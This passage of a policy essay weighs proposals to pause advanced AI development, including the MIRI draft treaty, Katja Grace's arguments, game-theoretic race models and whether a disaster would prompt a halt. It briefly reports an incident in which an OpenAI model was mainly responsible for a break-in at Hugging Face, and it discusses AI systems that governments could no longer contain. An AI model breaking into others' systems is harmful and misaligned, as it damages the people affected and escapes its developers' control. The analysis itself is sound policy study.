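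A halt becomes harder to maintain if computing power keeps growing while research stands still, and this qualitative result is more useful than the dates. The MIRI draft would let its council limit how many AI chips factories make each year, and the halt probably couldn't last for decades unless the council used that power.

A similar problem affects deals between companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that agree to slow down but can see a rival's progress only after the rival releases a product. The longer the delay before release, the larger the lead a firm can build in secret, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

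### Katja Grace's case for slowing down

Many people who feared advanced AI once dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, found this odd in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Her friends and colleagues were willing to attempt something as ambitious as designing a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it hopeless to ask people not to build a dangerous one. She had no firm view on which measures to take, but wanted people to be equally ambitious about both projects.

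Grace argued that restraint is common and that the economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The penicillin case shows that people can be slow to pursue something valuable, but not that they can deliberately refuse it once its value is clear.

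She also thought that when people heard about slowing AI, they pictured either terrorism or a miraculous world government and overlooked the options in between. Funders could move money to safer research, laboratories could publish less, and scientists could agree in advance when to stop. Some kinds of cooperation need no treaty. People everywhere avoid eating sand because they can see it would do them no good, and if everyone believed that a certain AI would kill its makers, they would avoid building it for the same reason.

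#### The fear that rivals will gain

The blogger Scott Alexander had objected that a campaign against AI would mostly slow down the United States and its more careful companies, leaving the future to less careful people elsewhere. The MIRI researchers accept much of this. They estimate that an American halt might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. They therefore propose a halt that includes everyone.

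Grace questioned whether the competition is an arms race. In her simplest model, building costs a country one unit, and a country that builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the other country does. She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which everybody loses ten units and the winner takes nothing. In that case, each country does best by copying the other, so both could safely hold back if each expected the other to do so.

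With the same payoffs, a country should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and never if it is above 90%. Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact percentages mean little, but they show how much the decision depends on what governments believe about the risk. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, and argue that this alone should justify a halt. In Grace's game, two governments that accepted that estimate would both be better off if neither built, but each would still be tempted to cheat. Good information might be enough to stop people who expect certain death, but governments that see a 10% risk would need inspectors to deter cheating.

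#### The fear of concentrated power

Any authority that tracks chips, interviews scientists and approves experiments could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and shared international control would reduce the risk of abuse.

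This reply is convincing only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. If it is many decades away, the treaty would create new surveillance powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The draft also gives the deciding votes to two governments, one of them a one-party state. Citizens of other countries would have little say over rules that affect their universities and companies.

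#### The loss of benefits

A halt would delay whatever good advanced AI could do. Grace noted that later generations might not mind waiting a little for a cure or a longer life, but people alive now could die before then. One of her own examples of restraint shows how much harm a delay can do. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while it killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

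The MIRI draft would reduce this loss by protecting existing models and specialised medical research, but it can't eliminate the loss because some discoveries may depend on more capable general-purpose systems. Scher and colleagues accept the remaining loss because they think the risk to everyone's life is greater. People who put that risk at one in a thousand could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

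#### The fear of a sudden jump

Another objection is that a halt could lead to a sudden burst of progress when it ended. In Gan's model, if each country's computing power doubled every six months, it would be sixteen times as great after two years. When the halt ended, this could make research four times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Developers might then pass through the most dangerous stages with little time to notice problems.

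Governments could reduce the jump in AI progress after a halt by limiting chip production during it and raising the compute limit gradually afterwards. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, so that better algorithms did not accumulate during the halt. They also suggest that governments could require developers to show years of success in solving safety problems before lifting the restrictions, and could let a single monitored project continue the work instead of allowing developers to compete again.

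Safety research during the halt could also make later progress less dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and a one-year halt by both countries lowers it to 27%. A two-year halt lowers it to 7%, but only if the first country to finish can somehow prevent the other from causing a disaster. If the second country carries on, the risk is still 79%.

### How long regulation might delay AI

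The Mechanize founders doubt that regulation can stop AI, but Maas is less pessimistic. *Explosive growth from AI automation* allows for some delay but finds no compelling reason to expect it to last decades.

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to their treaty. They expect political will to appear once leaders understand the danger. That may be too hopeful, since seeing the atomic bomb's power made Stalin more eager to have one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a plan that allows more time, though the plan is not a prediction of what governments will do. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, halt in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and start again in 2040.

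These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different lengths of time. A three-year delay would hardly matter to an economist studying growth over a century, but it could matter a great deal to engineers trying to make a particular system safe. Grace complained that people often treat any temporary delay as worthless. It seems reasonable to expect that regulation could slow AI by a few years, but a delay of decades is much harder to justify expecting.

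### Whether a disaster would help, and whether it would come in time

A disaster could supply the political will that the MIRI draft lacks. It would make the danger easier to believe, and governments might accept inspections that they would otherwise reject as an insult or a threat to their secrets. They could also act faster if they already had a treaty to adopt, as Germany could return to an existing timetable after Fukushima.

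But fear can also make an agreement less stable. In Gan's game, each country keeps its promise partly because the other would restart its own programme if it discovered cheating. If governments became convinced that a race would probably kill everyone, the victim of cheating might prefer to stay paused, and the threat would no longer be believable. With the 80% risk from Gan's scenario, an agreement becomes possible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and it stops being possible after 10.4 months.

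A disaster might also prompt some governments to prepare to evade a ban. Barnett warns that a country expecting a worldwide ban could stockpile chips beforehand. Negotiations after an accident would give it a reason and some time to do so.

Whether a halt after a disaster would come in time depends on which system causes the disaster. If a fairly weak model does serious harm, perhaps because criminals misuse it, governments could still prevent anyone from training a much more dangerous one. If the disaster comes from a model that can cause a catastrophe by itself or automate AI research, governments would need to control every computer capable of running that model, because it would already exist. The comparatively simple treaty that MIRI proposes would no longer be enough.

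Unfortunately, a disaster involving AI that can still be shut down is less likely to persuade anyone. OpenAI could still shut down the models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, which made the incident a useful warning, but it led only to short pauses and a voluntary accord. An accident terrible enough to make the American and Chinese governments reach an agreement is more likely to involve a system that they can no longer easily contain.

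Governments would also need time to put an agreement into practice. The draft allows 120 days just to gather the chips, and Scher and colleagues think reliable monitoring devices inside the chips could take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site. Governments that had already registered chips and trained inspectors could start much sooner, but they would have to do that work before a disaster convinced them it was necessary.
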